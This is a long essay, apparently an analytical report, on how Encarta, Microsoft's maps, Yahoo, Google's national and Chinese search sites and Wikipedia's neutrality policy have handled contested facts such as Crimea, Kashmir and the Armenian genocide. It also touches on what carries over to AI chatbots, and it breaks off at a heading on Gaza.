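# How search engines, encyclopedias and online maps have handled contested facts, and what carries over to AI chatbots

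## Contested facts, and the choices of the first digital encyclopedias and maps in the 1990s

An information intermediary is a service that stands between people and sources and decides what people see. Search engines, encyclopedias and online maps have done this for decades, and AI chatbots joined them in the 2020s. Most questions people bring to these services have uncontroversial answers, but some involve contested facts. A contested fact is a statement that governments or large groups dispute, whether or not the evidence for it is settled. Examples include where a border runs, what a territory is called and whether a massacre was a genocide. A company that publishes a map or an encyclopedia cannot avoid such questions, since leaving a space blank on a map is also a decision.

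For some thirty years, companies and volunteer communities have handled contested facts mainly by publishing separate versions for each country and separate editions in each language, writing rules on neutrality, and removing material when a court or government demanded it. These methods have been in use long enough for researchers to measure their effects and for governments to learn how to exploit them. The same questions now arise with chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), systems trained to generate text. A chatbot usually gives one composed reply where a search engine would list sources.

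### Two kinds of dispute

The line between India and Pakistan in Kashmir is a contested border. Taiwan is a contested place name. The Mail & Guardian's *Microsoft pays dear for insults through ignorance* (2004) reported that calling Taiwan a country or the Republic of China is an offense in China, and that police there questioned Microsoft employees about the company's wording. The mass killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire from 1915 is a contested atrocity, which genocide scholars call a genocide but the Turkish government does not.

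Disputes over a person's record are a little different, because the information can be accurate and the person may still object to a search engine showing it. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, objected that a search for his name still led to accurate newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to recover debts. Courts and regulators in different countries have not agreed on whether search engines should go on showing such notices.

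In some disputes, the evidence leaves the question open. Several people worked on devices that carried speech over a wire, so who "invented the telephone" depends on whether one counts the first working model, the first patent or the first useful product. In other disputes, the evidence settles the question but a government or group rejects the answer, as Turkey's government does with the Armenian genocide. Presenting competing claims as equals would therefore misinform readers about the genocide, though it would be accurate for the telephone.

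The same subject can include both a settled fact and one that is open to argument. Of two reports from the same summer on the same dispute over the Armenian genocide, one gave a death toll of at least 600,000 and the other 1.8 million. The number of dead is open to argument, but whether the killing happened is not. A careless editor, or a government with an interest in the matter, can make uncertainty about the number look like uncertainty about the event.

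### Five choices, and the question of Crimea

"Which country is Crimea in?" can mean who controls the peninsula or whose territory it legally is. Few dispute that Russia took it from Ukraine in 2014 and has controlled it since. On the legal question, the United Nations' *The situation in the temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine* (2026) records a debate in which Ukraine's deputy foreign minister described Crimea as still under Russian occupation on September 1, 2026, and protested that Russia was about to hold parliamentary elections there. Russia's representative answered that talk of occupation was politically and legally untenable.

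That answer concerns the other question, who has legal title. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, argued in 2014 that a referendum on March 16 had reunified Crimea with Russia, and that an arbitrary decision in 1954 had given the region to Ukraine. Most of the states that voted disagreed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Calling upon States Not to Recognize Changes* (2014) records 100 votes in favor of Ukraine's territorial integrity, 11 against and 58 abstentions. The resolution called on states, international organizations and specialized agencies not to recognize any change in Crimea's status. It was non-binding and was not addressed to companies.

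The Assembly has kept to this position. In the UN General Assembly's *Situation of human rights in the temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine* (2025), member states condemned Russia's "temporary occupation" of Crimea and reaffirmed that they did not recognize the annexation. The vote that December was 79 to 16, with 73 abstentions. The two votes are not fully comparable, because the later text also deals with detention, deportation, schooling and the wider war, and a state could abstain over any of these. Still, 79 is well under half of the UN's 193 members, so an editor who wanted to write that most countries regard Crimea as Ukrainian would need better support than that vote. Britain's ambassador Archie Young was blunter than the resolution, telling the Assembly's human rights committee on November 18, 2026, that "Crimea is Ukraine," according to Newsroom America's *'Crimea is Ukraine'*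 (2026).

A service that receives the question has five choices.

| Choice | What a user might get |
|---|---|
| State one answer | "Ukraine" |
| Report every claim | "Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014 and claims it as its own. The UN General Assembly does not recognize the annexation and regards Crimea as part of Ukraine." |
| Vary the answer by country | "Russia" for a user in Moscow, "Ukraine" for a user in Kyiv |
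| Vary the answer by language | One account in Russian and another in Ukrainian, wherever the reader is |
| Leave it out | A map with no border drawn there, or no reply |

The single answer is short and the same for everyone. "Ukraine" matches the Assembly's position on who legally owns the territory, but is little help to a traveler who wants to know whose guards are at the crossing. "Russia" would help the traveler, but on a map whose other lines follow recognized borders, it would amount to accepting the annexation. Either answer can also be illegal in some countries or lose the company a market.

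Reporting every claim covers both who controls a territory and who has legal title to it, but it makes the text longer. The editor must also decide which claim comes first and how much space each one gets, a problem that Wikipedia's volunteers tried to solve with a written neutrality rule. Mapmakers have fewer options than writers. They can draw a border as a solid line, a dashed line or not at all, and a dashed line shows that a dispute exists but nothing about its merits.

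A country version of a service is shown only to users in one country, based on the web domain they use or their detected location. Map companies later used country versions to handle Crimea. A language edition of an encyclopedia is written separately in one language and is open to readers in any country. Many people in Ukraine read Russian, so a reader in Kyiv can compare the Russian and Ukrainian accounts, while a user whom a company has sorted by location may never learn that another version exists. An LLM's answers can differ by language even if no one at the company chose that.

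Leaving a disputed border off a map is attractive because no government can object to where the line is drawn. But users learn nothing from the omission, and often cannot tell whether it was deliberate or the map just lacks detail.

### Five tests

Methods this different need common measures, and five will serve for all the services that follow.

- Accuracy: whether the answer fits the evidence, including the evidence on how open the matter still is.
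- Consistency between users: whether two people who ask the same thing learn the same thing, wherever they live and whatever language they use.
- Disclosure: whether the user can find out that a dispute exists, that other users see something else, or that something is missing.
- A way to contest an answer: whether a reader, or the person described, can take a complaint to someone with the power to change the text.
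- Resistance to pressure: whether the answer stays as it is when a government or an organized group wants it changed and the evidence has not moved.

A service can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, a service that gives every user the same false answer is still consistent. An easy complaints procedure helps someone whom an encyclopedia has wronged, but it also helps a government ministry with a large staff to file complaints.

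### Encarta's national editions

Microsoft launched Encarta, an encyclopedia on CD-ROM, in 1993. It built the first edition on the text of Funk & Wagnalls, an American encyclopedia, and later sold editions in German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Dutch and Japanese. Microsoft did more than translate for these editions. It also licensed material from national publishers, such as the Winkler Prins encyclopedia for the Dutch edition, so some differences between editions probably came from the licensed text. Microsoft seems to have chosen others to match what buyers in a given country expected to read.

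The standard example of disagreement between Encarta's national editions became the invention of the telephone. A student's blog post, *Microsoft's Encarta Tells Two Different Stories* (2009), quotes it from *The Business of Media*, a textbook by David Croteau and William Hoynes. The American, British and German editions credited Alexander Graham Bell, while the Italian edition credited Antonio Meucci, an Italian American candlemaker who had beaten Bell by five years. That gap matches the patent records, since Meucci filed notice of an invention with the US patent office in 1871 and Bell received his patent in 1876. Both accounts could therefore be supported by a true date, and the editions disagreed about what counts as inventing.

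The invention of the telephone is therefore an open dispute. As the student suggested, every edition could have handled it with a single sentence naming both men. Microsoft instead named only one man in each edition, and which one depended on the market. The result is forgivable on accuracy but plainly fails on consistency. Disclosure was also weak, partly because a family that had bought one disc had no reason to buy the Italian one and check.

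In April 1997 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, wrote a newspaper column about writing encyclopedias for different regions. South Africa's *Sunday Times* ran it under the headline "The facts depend on where you are coming from." The headline is half right about the invention of the telephone, because the documents are the same in Rome and in Boston and only the emphasis changes. It is much worse as a general rule, because it would allow a publisher to describe a genocide in one country's edition and leave it out of another's, even when the evidence is settled.

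Robert McHenry, editor-in-chief of the rival *Encyclopædia Britannica*, accused Microsoft of "pandering to local prejudices." He had a commercial motive to criticize Microsoft, but the charge can be judged apart from it. Croteau and Hoynes worried that a company comfortable selling different histories to different countries might do the same for different groups at home.

In June 2000, Encarta's editors asked Helen Fein, who directed the Institute for the Study of Genocide, to revise the article on genocide she had written for the encyclopedia in 1996. Her article had included the mass killing of Armenians as a genocide. The editors also asked Ronald Grigor Suny, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, to revise the entry on Armenia. Fein told the Harvard Gazette that the editors cited customer complaints and an internal review, which had concluded that there were two sides to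 the story (*Belfer Center associate holds ground in genocide debate*, 2000). She refused to play down the killings.

It is not entirely clear how much of this was Turkey's doing. Fein said it was obvious to her that the Turkish government was pressing Microsoft directly, which is an informed inference. *No historical rewrite* (2000), in the British education magazine Tes, relayed a report from the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that Turkey had threatened the company with reprisals. The pressure on the authors came from Microsoft. According to Democracy Now!'s *Under Pressure From Turkey, Microsoft Attempts to Write Armenian Genocide Out of History Books*, the company told them that if they did not agree to certain revisions, it would publish the revised text without their names.

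In the end Fein's text stayed as it was, with an addition. The new wording said that Turkey denied Ottoman responsibility for the deaths and disputed the term genocide, and that the Council of Europe, the European Parliament, several national legislatures and independent genocide scholars had affirmed that it was genocide. This is a good example of reporting every claim, because it presents the denial as one government's position, names those who reject it, and leaves the article's own account intact. Fein said she was surprised that the editors gave way, and thought that she and Suny had persuaded them how badly Encarta's integrity could suffer.

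It was the two scholars who resisted the pressure. They had signed their work, had reputations outside the company and could take the story to the press. If Microsoft's own staff had written the entry unsigned, the internal review's decision might well have been final.

### The Windows time-zone map

By then Microsoft had already had trouble with a government over a map. Windows 95, released in August 1995, let users set the clock with a small colored world map of time zones. Within days the Indian government objected that the map showed part of Kashmir outside India's borders.

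In an internal email that week, Microsoft developer Eric Johnson reported that India had banned all sales of Windows 95 and was threatening to ban every other Microsoft product. Solomon (1995), in *Win 95 banned in India due to timezone map*, forwarded the email to a mailing list for people who maintain time-zone data. The difference on the map came to about a dozen pixels. Johnson explained that Microsoft had used the same map as the UN, "so we thought it correct." Indian customs still refused to let in software whose maps placed Jammu and Kashmir in Pakistan and China, according to an *Economic Times* report quoted in the same message.

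Johnson's team considered redrawing the border to suit India but decided against it, because nobody could tell how long the new line would stay correct. Instead, they shipped a special English release for India with the map disabled. This combined two of the five choices, making a separate version for one country and leaving out the disputed content. For later products, Johnson wanted a time-zone picker that left out the disputed border for everyone, so that Microsoft would not have to make another Indian version.

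Tom Edwards, Microsoft's senior geopolitical strategist, gave a rather different account some years later. According to Edwards, as reported by silicon.com and repeated in MultiLingual's *MS owns up to locale glitches*, Microsoft had colored eight pixels out of 800,000 a different shade of green and had to recall 200,000 copies. "It cost millions," he said. Johnson's email, which mentions new discs but no recall, is better evidence of how Microsoft fixed the problem, because Johnson was working on the fix at the time. Edwards's "millions" is the only figure for the cost. The Mail & Guardian reported hundreds of millions of dollars in lost business, but that total covered all of Microsoft's blunders of this type, of which Kashmir was one of the most expensive.

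Edwards belonged to a geopolitical strategy team that checked products for such trouble before release, and Microsoft also started geography classes for its staff. Edwards said the mistakes came from ignorance, but that the countries concerned always took them for deliberate policy. The team could give advice but could not stop a release. When Edwards noticed that a fighting game used a chant from the Koran as background music, he asked the company to withdraw it. Microsoft released the game in the United States anyway, believing nobody would notice, and pulled it worldwide after Saudi Arabia protested three months later.

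Better knowledge of geography could not settle which side's version Microsoft should print. Edwards openly said that the company decided such disputes on commercial grounds. After Turkey arrested Microsoft employees over maps that showed Kurdistan as a separate entity, the company took Kurdistan off all its maps. Edwards conceded that this offended Kurds, but Turkey was a much more important market, and he called the choice "a hard commercial decision, not political." Over Taiwan, Microsoft stopped using the word "country" and labeled places "regions or districts" in its software worldwide. Users in Brazil or Norway therefore saw wording that suited Beijing, with no explanation on the screen. A company that decides this way resists pressure only when the market on the other side is large enough, and the Kurds did not even have a state that could ban its products.

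In all these cases Microsoft had written, commissioned or licensed the words and drawn the maps. An offended government knew whom to threaten, and the company could change the disputed text or border itself. A search engine mostly points to pages that other people have written. Its operator decides which pages to list and in what order, but cannot correct a sentence about Armenia or move a border in Kashmir on someone else's site.

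## Search engines and their country versions, 2000 to 2010

In April 2000 the League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA), a French association, wrote to Yahoo in California to complain about its auction site, where users offered hundreds of Nazi objects for sale every day. Displaying such objects is illegal in France. Yahoo, which ran a search engine as well as auctions, already had a French site that followed French law. But the auctions were on yahoo.com, and anyone in France could reach them by typing the address or clicking a link on the French home page.

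### Yahoo and the Paris court

LICRA gave Yahoo eight days to stop but sued after five, according to a later ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006). On May 22, Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez of the County Court of Paris ordered Yahoo to make it impossible for people in France to use yahoo.com to reach the auctions or any other site that defended Nazism or denied Nazi crimes. Yahoo objected that a French court had no authority over a service aimed at Americans and run from American servers. It also argued that enforcing the order in the United States would violate the First Amendment, and that it had no technical means of blocking only users in France.

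Gomez put the technical question to three experts: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, who had co-designed the internet's basic protocols. Every internet connection has an IP address, a number that the access provider assigns from its own stock, and databases match those numbers to countries. The French association of access providers told the experts that about 79 percent of its members' connections had recognizably French addresses. A survey had found that the association's members served 87 percent of people who went online from home. Multiplying the two figures gives 69 percent, and the experts settled on about 70. The exceptions included AOL's customers in France, whose connections appeared to come from Virginia.

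Laurie and Wallon proposed asking users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality on their honor, which they thought would bring the success rate close to 90 percent. Cerf disagreed in a separate note. He wrote that users could lie, and that it was hard to see why people all over the world should have to say where they were because of a French court order.

The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), issued on November 20, gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay. Gomez's best argument was that Yahoo already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so either it could locate them or it was misleading its advertisers. He added that Yahoo already banned human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals from its auctions, and that banning Nazi symbols too would cost it very little.

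Yahoo did something close to that in January 2001, when it banned items associated with hate groups from its auctions worldwide instead of hiding them from French users. "It goes beyond what we could have hoped for," LICRA's Marc Knobel told the Associated Press, in a story that Bell reposted. Yahoo told the American courts that it had adopted the policy for independent reasons. That is hard to believe because the ban came six weeks after the second order, although the policy did not match the order exactly. A US judge later found that yahoo.com still offered a copy of *Mein Kampf*, along with Nazi-era stamps and coins, and that its search engine still led to sites denying the Holocaust.

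Yahoo sued in California instead of appealing in France, asking for a ruling that the French orders had no force in California. In 2001 Judge Jeremy Fogel held that the First Amendment prevented American courts from enforcing them, adding that the French had "made a different judgment based upon their own experience" (quoted in Cooper). Yahoo lost on appeal in January 2006 for procedural reasons. Three of the eleven Ninth Circuit judges thought the California court had no jurisdiction over the French associations, and three others thought the dispute was not ready for a decision. Those six outvoted the five who wanted the case to proceed, so the appeals court never ruled on free speech. The French court never collected a penalty. French courts also acquitted Yahoo's former chief executive, Tim Koogle, of criminal charges over the auctions (JURIST 2005).

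The case badly weakened the belief that the web could ignore borders. In 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow had declared that governments had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Companies argued more modestly that they could not tell where their visitors were, and so would have to obey the strictest law anywhere. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith thought the French decision had demolished this argument. In *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, an article for the *Financial Times*, he pointed out that the demand for location technology had first come from online shops, which wanted to market and price by country. But he thought a country could enforce its rules only against companies with assets on its territory.

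Goldsmith later wrote a book on the subject with Tim Wu. *Enforcing Law Online*, Kerr's (2007) review of the book, cites their figure that location services could at best identify a user's country with 99 percent accuracy. In their account, Yahoo gave in partly because France might have seized its property there. Since Yahoo dropped the auctions for everyone, the case is better evidence that a country can put pressure on a company through its local property than that filtering works. Google, by contrast, built country filters and kept them running.

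### How Google filtered its French and German sites

By 2002 Google was doing roughly what Yahoo had told Gomez was impossible, and apparently without any court order. It worked like this:

1. When someone in Germany opened google.com, Google looked up the location of the IP address and usually sent the person to google.de.
2. google.de searched the same index as google.com, which held about 2.5 billion pages.
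3. Before displaying the results, Google dropped any that came from sites on its list for Germany.
4. The remaining results moved up, leaving no gap.

*Localized Google Search Result Exclusions* (2002), by Jonathan Zittrain and Benjamin Edelman of Harvard's Berkman Center, examined Google's filtering from outside the company. It suggested that the filter was a simple addition at the end of the search process, because it missed some pages from banned sites when their addresses were written in an unusual form. Google also kept offering stored copies of pages from the sites it had removed. One example was a search for "stormfront," the name of an American neo-Nazi site. A screenshot in the paper shows that google.de left out the first three results on google.com and began with the fourth.

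google.com stayed complete, and people in France or Germany could still use it. Google's deputy general counsel explained the rule to the US Senate some years later. Wong (2008), in *Testimony of Nicole Wong*, said that Google applied Argentine law to its Argentine site and German law to its German one, but did not apply foreign law to removals from google.com. This limited the effect of each country's law to that country's version. It also let Google tell a government that it had complied while the material was one click away. In practice few people made that click. Fortune (2016) reported that the vast majority of Google searches outside the United States took place on national versions, in an article about Google's later move to filtering by the user's location.

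### The test of October 2002

Zittrain and Edelman began with a tip about one site, then listed several thousand that they knew or expected to be controversial, mostly for white supremacist or related content. For each site, they ran the same query on google.com, google.fr and google.de between October 4 and 21, 2002. Because Google required some search term, the query asked for every page on the site that did not contain a string of gibberish. This gave them the number of the site's pages that each version would show, and they recorded the sites for which the numbers differed.

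The researchers found 113 sites that were wholly or partly missing from google.fr. Of these, 65 were also missing from google.de, and no site was missing from the German version alone. The Swiss version seemed to have the same exclusions as the French one. The researchers could only find sites they had thought to test, so 113 is a minimum. The count also doesn't measure what share of French searches the filter affected, which was probably tiny.

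Google did not tell users about any of this. *Google Found Censoring Extremist Websites* (Delucia, 2002), an article in the Harvard student newspaper, reported that someone who searched only for removed material got the standard message that the search "did not match any documents." That message was false, because Google had found matching documents and withheld them. The French and German sites disclosed less than Microsoft's Encarta, whose buyers at least knew that they owned an Italian or a German edition.

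Edelman said that some of the missing sites broke French and German laws on hate speech and Holocaust denial. Others were harder to explain, including several fundamentalist Christian and anti-abortion sites. Some sites were still excluded after the owner had changed the content or the domain had become empty, and Google had apparently never checked them again. Other domains may have passed to new owners unconnected to the original site. Zittrain thought the removals came from informal requests, probably by people in the two governments. If so, no judge had reviewed them, and site owners had no decision to appeal.

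Google answered in a statement to the news site internetnews.com, which published it in *Google Filters Sites in France and Germany*. The company confirmed that it removed sites that might conflict with local law. It said that it considered each credible complaint case by case and that "we only react to requests that come to us." Those requests came from users and business partners as well as government agencies, so a private person's complaint could apparently get a site removed from a whole country's version of Google. The company would not say how many sites it had removed.

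The law alone does not seem to explain what Google removed. For *Revisiting Google Censorship In Germany & France*, a writer at the trade site Search Engine Watch looked up five of the sites missing from Google on Yahoo's French and German versions. Yahoo listed them with little or no difference from its American site. The writer suggested that Google may have been too eager, or that officials may have sent complaints only to Google and forgotten about other search engines. Five checks are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but either way, French users got different results from two search engines subject to the same laws.

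### Notices, and an archive of demands

Google already had a better way of handling removals. In the spring of 2002 the Church of Scientology complained that a site in Norway critical of the church infringed its copyright, and Google removed pages from its results under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law. After free-speech advocates protested, Google told users that results were missing and linked to the letter demanding their removal. CBS News' *Google Sites Censored?* reported that Google also agreed to send copyright demands to Chilling Effects, a public archive now called Lumen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, ran the archive with legal clinics at several American universities.

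Edelman proposed a similar "placeholder" wherever Google removed a site because of a government. Google said in October 2002 that it was exploring ways to disclose such removals, and by the end of 2005 it had extended the notices to them. French and German users now saw a line at the bottom of the page with the number of results Google had removed in response to a legal request and a link to the archive. In a 2008 talk, *The Politics of Internet Control and Delegated Censorship*, the archive's founder, Wendy Seltzer, described a search from Germany for photographs of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, on the shock site rotten.com. Google reported that it had removed 23 results. According to the linked entry, from December 2005, a German regulatory body had reported an address as illegal.

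This was a big improvement on a false "no documents" message, because users now knew that something was missing and who had objected to it. They still learned little about why. The entry in Seltzer's example did not identify the law, which was Germany's ban on glorifying violence, or indicate that Google had removed all of rotten.com, including its political commentary. Seltzer also noted that a search engine can remove a page without its author knowing. An author who gets a demand directly can change the page, fight the claim or accept being blocked in that country.

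In 2010 Google began publishing a transparency report, which regularly gave the number of demands it received from governments. Its European policy blog announced the seventh set of figures in Google's *Transparency Report* (2013). These totals are useful for comparing governments, but not for someone looking at a particular page of results.

### google.cn, 2006 to 2010

In China, Google tried the same combination of a local filter, a notice and an unfiltered google.com. It had offered a Chinese-language version of google.com since 2000, from servers outside the country. In the autumn of 2002 the Chinese government blocked the site for about two weeks, and afterward access stayed slow and unreliable. Elliot Schrage, a Google vice president, told Congress in February 2006 that users in China could not reach google.com about 10 percent of the time, and that its pages took over seven times as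 long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine (Schrage 2006, *Testimony of Google Inc*). Baidu's share of the market had risen from 2.5 percent in 2003 to 46 percent in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30 percent.

Google launched google.cn in January 2006 with a filter run by its own staff. Human Rights Watch's *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China* reports that the Chinese government did not supply a list of what to remove, so Google's employees compiled one by testing which words and addresses Chinese access providers blocked. Nart Villeneuve tested the filter the week it launched for the OpenNet Initiative, an academic project on internet censorship. *Google.cn Filtering* (Villeneuve, 2006) found that Google had removed whole sites, including BBC News, Human Rights Watch and the free web host GeoCities, as well as individual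 pages elsewhere whose addresses contained the name of a banned site. The filter could also be quite precise, removing only the Chinese-language part of a site about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement.

Google argued that a fast, filtered search engine would give people in China more information than a slow and often unreachable one. Schrage estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2 percent of queries. The company promised to notify users whenever it removed results, to link to google.com from the home page, and not to host email or blogs in China, where the police could demand users' data. Andrew McLaughlin, Google's senior policy counsel, wrote, "Filtering our search results clearly compromises our mission," but argued that offering no service at all would compromise it far more. Gruber (2006) liked the candor but accused McLaughlin of presenting a government block as a technical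 fault. Two weeks later, Schrage told Congress more directly that filtering by Chinese access providers was to blame.

The 2 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most searches anywhere are for things that don't interest a censor, such as weather, games and local businesses. For someone searching for information about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the relevant figure was the share of results missing from that search.

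The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2006) told Congress that Western companies should use their superior technology and market dominance to resist censorship. The market figures do not support the claim of dominance well for Google, which by then was losing badly to Baidu in China. Any leverage Google had probably came from its reputation and the embarrassment that a public departure would cause.

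Some Chinese bloggers called google.cn the "Castrated Google." Others, such as Michael Anti, whose blog Microsoft had deleted in December 2005, thought Google had weighed the human consequences with some care. A more practical worry was that google.cn would make google.com easier to block, since people would still have some kind of Google. In late May and early June 2006, around the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, users in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou reported that they couldn't reach google.com while google.cn worked normally.

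Search Engine Watch called it hypocritical to condemn google.cn without also protesting against the French and German removals. The criticism was partly fair, because in 2002 Google filtered its European results at least as secretively as it later did in China. But by 2006 a German user could find out how many results were missing and who had complained, while google.cn displayed only a general notice that results were incomplete under Chinese law. The laws were also very different. Germany banned Nazi propaganda, on a subject where the evidence is settled, whereas the Chinese government wanted to hide well-documented events and criticism of itself.

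Search companies had no official list of what to remove in China, which made things worse. Forbes (2008) reported in June on a study in which Villeneuve compared the Chinese versions of Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine with Baidu. The four companies removed different material. Google at times blocked the BBC while Yahoo allowed it, and Microsoft removed entries from the Chinese Wikipedia that even Baidu listed. Villeneuve concluded that the government was leaving companies to guess. Ron Deibert, who directed the project, warned that eager companies would then filter material that China did not block.

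Google had presented the link from google.cn to google.com as a safeguard, but in 2009 the Chinese authorities treated it as a loophole. According to a US embassy cable from that May, which WikiLeaks later published, a member of the Politburo had searched for his own name on google.com and found criticism of himself. The government demanded that Google remove the link, and Google refused.

On January 12, 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it and more than twenty other companies, and that it was no longer willing to censor google.cn. Search Engine Land's *Baidu* reported that people in China who looked for this announcement on Baidu would not have found it. In March Google began sending visitors from google.cn to its unfiltered site in Hong Kong. David Drummond, its chief legal officer, explained the decision in a statement that zhaoJian reposted. Users on the mainland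 still had to reach the Hong Kong site through China's own network filters.

### Google against Baidu

Google's argument for google.cn depended on the site being better than what Chinese users would otherwise have, and in 2006 it was. Human Rights Watch's *Comparative Analysis of Search Engine Censorship* found that google.cn and Microsoft's new Chinese search engine gave significantly better access to information than Baidu. Human Rights Watch had no reason to flatter Google, since it was one of the company's critics and google.cn had delisted its website. Yahoo was also foreign, but Human Rights Watch found that it censored more heavily than its competitors. In August 2006 the organization searched Yahoo for Dongzhou, a village where police had shot at demonstrators in 2005. Most of the first three pages of results on yahoo.com were about the shooting, but none of those on Yahoo's Chinese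 site were.

The network between a user and a search engine can also affect which results the user can open. In 2011, after Google's move to Hong Kong, Jiang (2014) searched Baidu and Google for 316 events that had drawn wide attention on the Chinese internet, then tried to open the first ten links for each from China.

| Result of opening the links from China | Baidu | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Links tested | 3,160 | 3,160 |
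| Broken links | 125 | 91 |
| Filtered by the search engine | 22 | 10 |
| Blocked by China's network filters | 24 | 299 |
| All inaccessible links | 171 | 400 |

About one in eight of Google's links failed, compared with one in nineteen of Baidu's. Google's users could still see that the blocked pages existed and read a line or two from them. Baidu may have had fewer blocked links because it left such pages out of its results, which a test of visible links cannot detect. Jiang also found that the two search engines seldom listed the same pages for an event, so their users learned about it from different sources.

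Later evidence suggests that foreign search engines do not necessarily censor less than Chinese ones. *Missing Links* (Knockel, Kato and Dirks, 2023) compared Baidu with the Chinese version of Microsoft's Bing. Baidu had more censorship rules, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results, and Bing restricted more websites. Google's better showing in 2006 therefore seems to have come from choices that Microsoft, another American company in the same market, did not make.

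### What users did with the notices

There is more evidence that the notices influenced other companies than that they influenced users. Wong told the Senate in 2008 that Baidu and other leading Chinese search engines had begun disclosing removals after google.cn did. Google had an interest in saying so, but Human Rights Watch had independently seen Yahoo's Chinese site add a notice in July 2006. Yahoo put the notice at the bottom of every results page, whatever the search, so users could not tell from it which searches Yahoo had censored.

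Seltzer provides the best figure on users themselves, which is that about 200,000 people in a given month clicked through to Chilling Effects from the notices on Google's non-American sites. That is a lot of people for an archive of legal letters, and it shows that some users noticed the line at the bottom of the page and wanted to know more. Without a count of how often Google displayed the notices, it is impossible to tell whether this was a large share of the people who saw them. A click also doesn't show whether the person went on to find the missing page, complained to anyone or changed their mind about the subject.

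In June 2006 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told reporters that most of its users in China used google.com rather than google.cn. He gave no numbers, and many Chinese users had been using google.com for years before google.cn existed, so this is weak evidence that the notice or the link sent anyone to google.com. Chinese users reacted much more visibly when google.com became unreachable that spring. Bloggers posted a picture of a voodoo doll representing whoever was responsible and invited readers to click on it to add a pin.

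## Wikipedia's neutrality rule and its separate language editions, 2001 to 2026

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched Wikipedia, an online encyclopedia, in 2001. Almost any reader can rewrite a Wikipedia page, whereas a search engine's staff can hide a page but not rewrite it. Volunteers write the articles and the rules for writing them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that hosts the site, leaves editorial decisions to them and steps in only rarely, over legal or safety problems. A government that dislikes a sentence about Kashmir therefore has no editor-in-chief to complain to. But people who disagree about Kashmir have to share one article, so they need some way to settle what goes into it.

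### The neutrality rule and its parts

Wikipedia's rule for contested facts is the neutral point of view, or NPOV. Editors must represent every significant view that reliable sources have published "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias." The editors of an article cannot set the rule aside, even if they all agree to.

Two other policies support the neutrality rule. The verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check a claim against a reliable published source, so even an editor who is certain that a claim is true has to find one. The ban on original research bars editors from adding their own discoveries or arguments. Together, these policies mean that editors have to settle what reliable sources have published rather than what is true, and they can sometimes agree on that even when they will never agree on the truth.

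How an editor should word a claim depends on its standing in those sources.

| Standing of the claim | What editors should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested fact | State it plainly, without "according to" | The sky is blue |
| Opinion or value judgment | Attribute it to whoever holds it | A named critic's view of a film |
| Claim on which reliable sources seriously disagree | Describe each side and attribute its view | Whether Bell or Meucci invented the telephone |
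| View of a tiny minority | Leave it out, except in an article about that view | The Earth is flat |

Under the rule's due weight requirement, each view gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among editors or the public. In a 2003 mailing-list post, Wales suggested as a rough test that an editor should be able to cite commonly accepted reference works for a majority view and name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. He wrote that a view almost nobody holds does not belong in Wikipedia, even if it is true and the editor can prove it.

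Even correct attribution can mislead. The policy's example is a sentence in which Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a program of extermination and David Irving disputes it. The sentence makes the overwhelming majority of historians and a tiny fringe look like two individuals who disagree. The Encarta editors who told Helen Fein that there were two sides to the Armenian genocide were close to making the same mistake.

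Neutral articles can rely on biased sources. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, explain that editors distinguish bias from unreliability. A government's website may give only the official position but still be the best source for that position. Wikipedia has no fixed list of approved publications. The English edition keeps a summary of past decisions about frequently disputed sources, but editors judge a source by the claim it has to support. For instance, they accept HuffPost on subjects other than politics. Four of the paper's five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they have an interest in presenting the rule favorably, but their account matches the policy's text.

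### Talk pages, edit histories and arbitration

Every article has a talk page, where editors argue about its content, and a history that records each change, its time and the account that made it. When two editors keep undoing each other's work, they are supposed to stop and discuss the dispute on the talk page. If that fails, they can ask the wider community to comment, and someone who took no part in the discussion then judges whether it has reached a consensus.

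Administrators, who are experienced volunteers with extra powers, can also restrict who edits a page. Columbia Journalism Review reports that only people whose accounts are more than thirty days old and who have made over 500 edits may change articles on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and Russia's war in Ukraine. This keeps out crowds of new accounts from social media campaigns, but it also means that ordinary readers who spot a mistake can only ask someone else to fix it.

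The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, which editors elect. It rules on editors' behavior, not the wording of articles. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper produced by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported that arbitrators in a case about Israeli-Palestinian articles voted 8 to 6 against banning one editor from the site. A majority then imposed a suspended ban, which the committee could activate quickly if there was further trouble.

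Because the committee sanctions people, text written by banned editors can stay in the articles. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, complained in *Damage Done* in October 2026 that nobody had reviewed those editors' work. The following month, Tech for Palestine, which campaigns on the other side of the conflict, accused the League and its allies in *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) of exposing and intimidating editors and pressuring the arbitrators. Both organizations want the articles to change in their favor, but the League's complaint identifies a real gap in arbitration, whatever one thinks of the edits it objects to.

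All this is far more disclosure than the line Google put at the bottom of its German results. A reader who wonders why an article uses a certain word can usually find the argument over it, with dates. But finding it may take hours, and the article itself may contain no sign of the argument.

### How "Gaza genocide" should open

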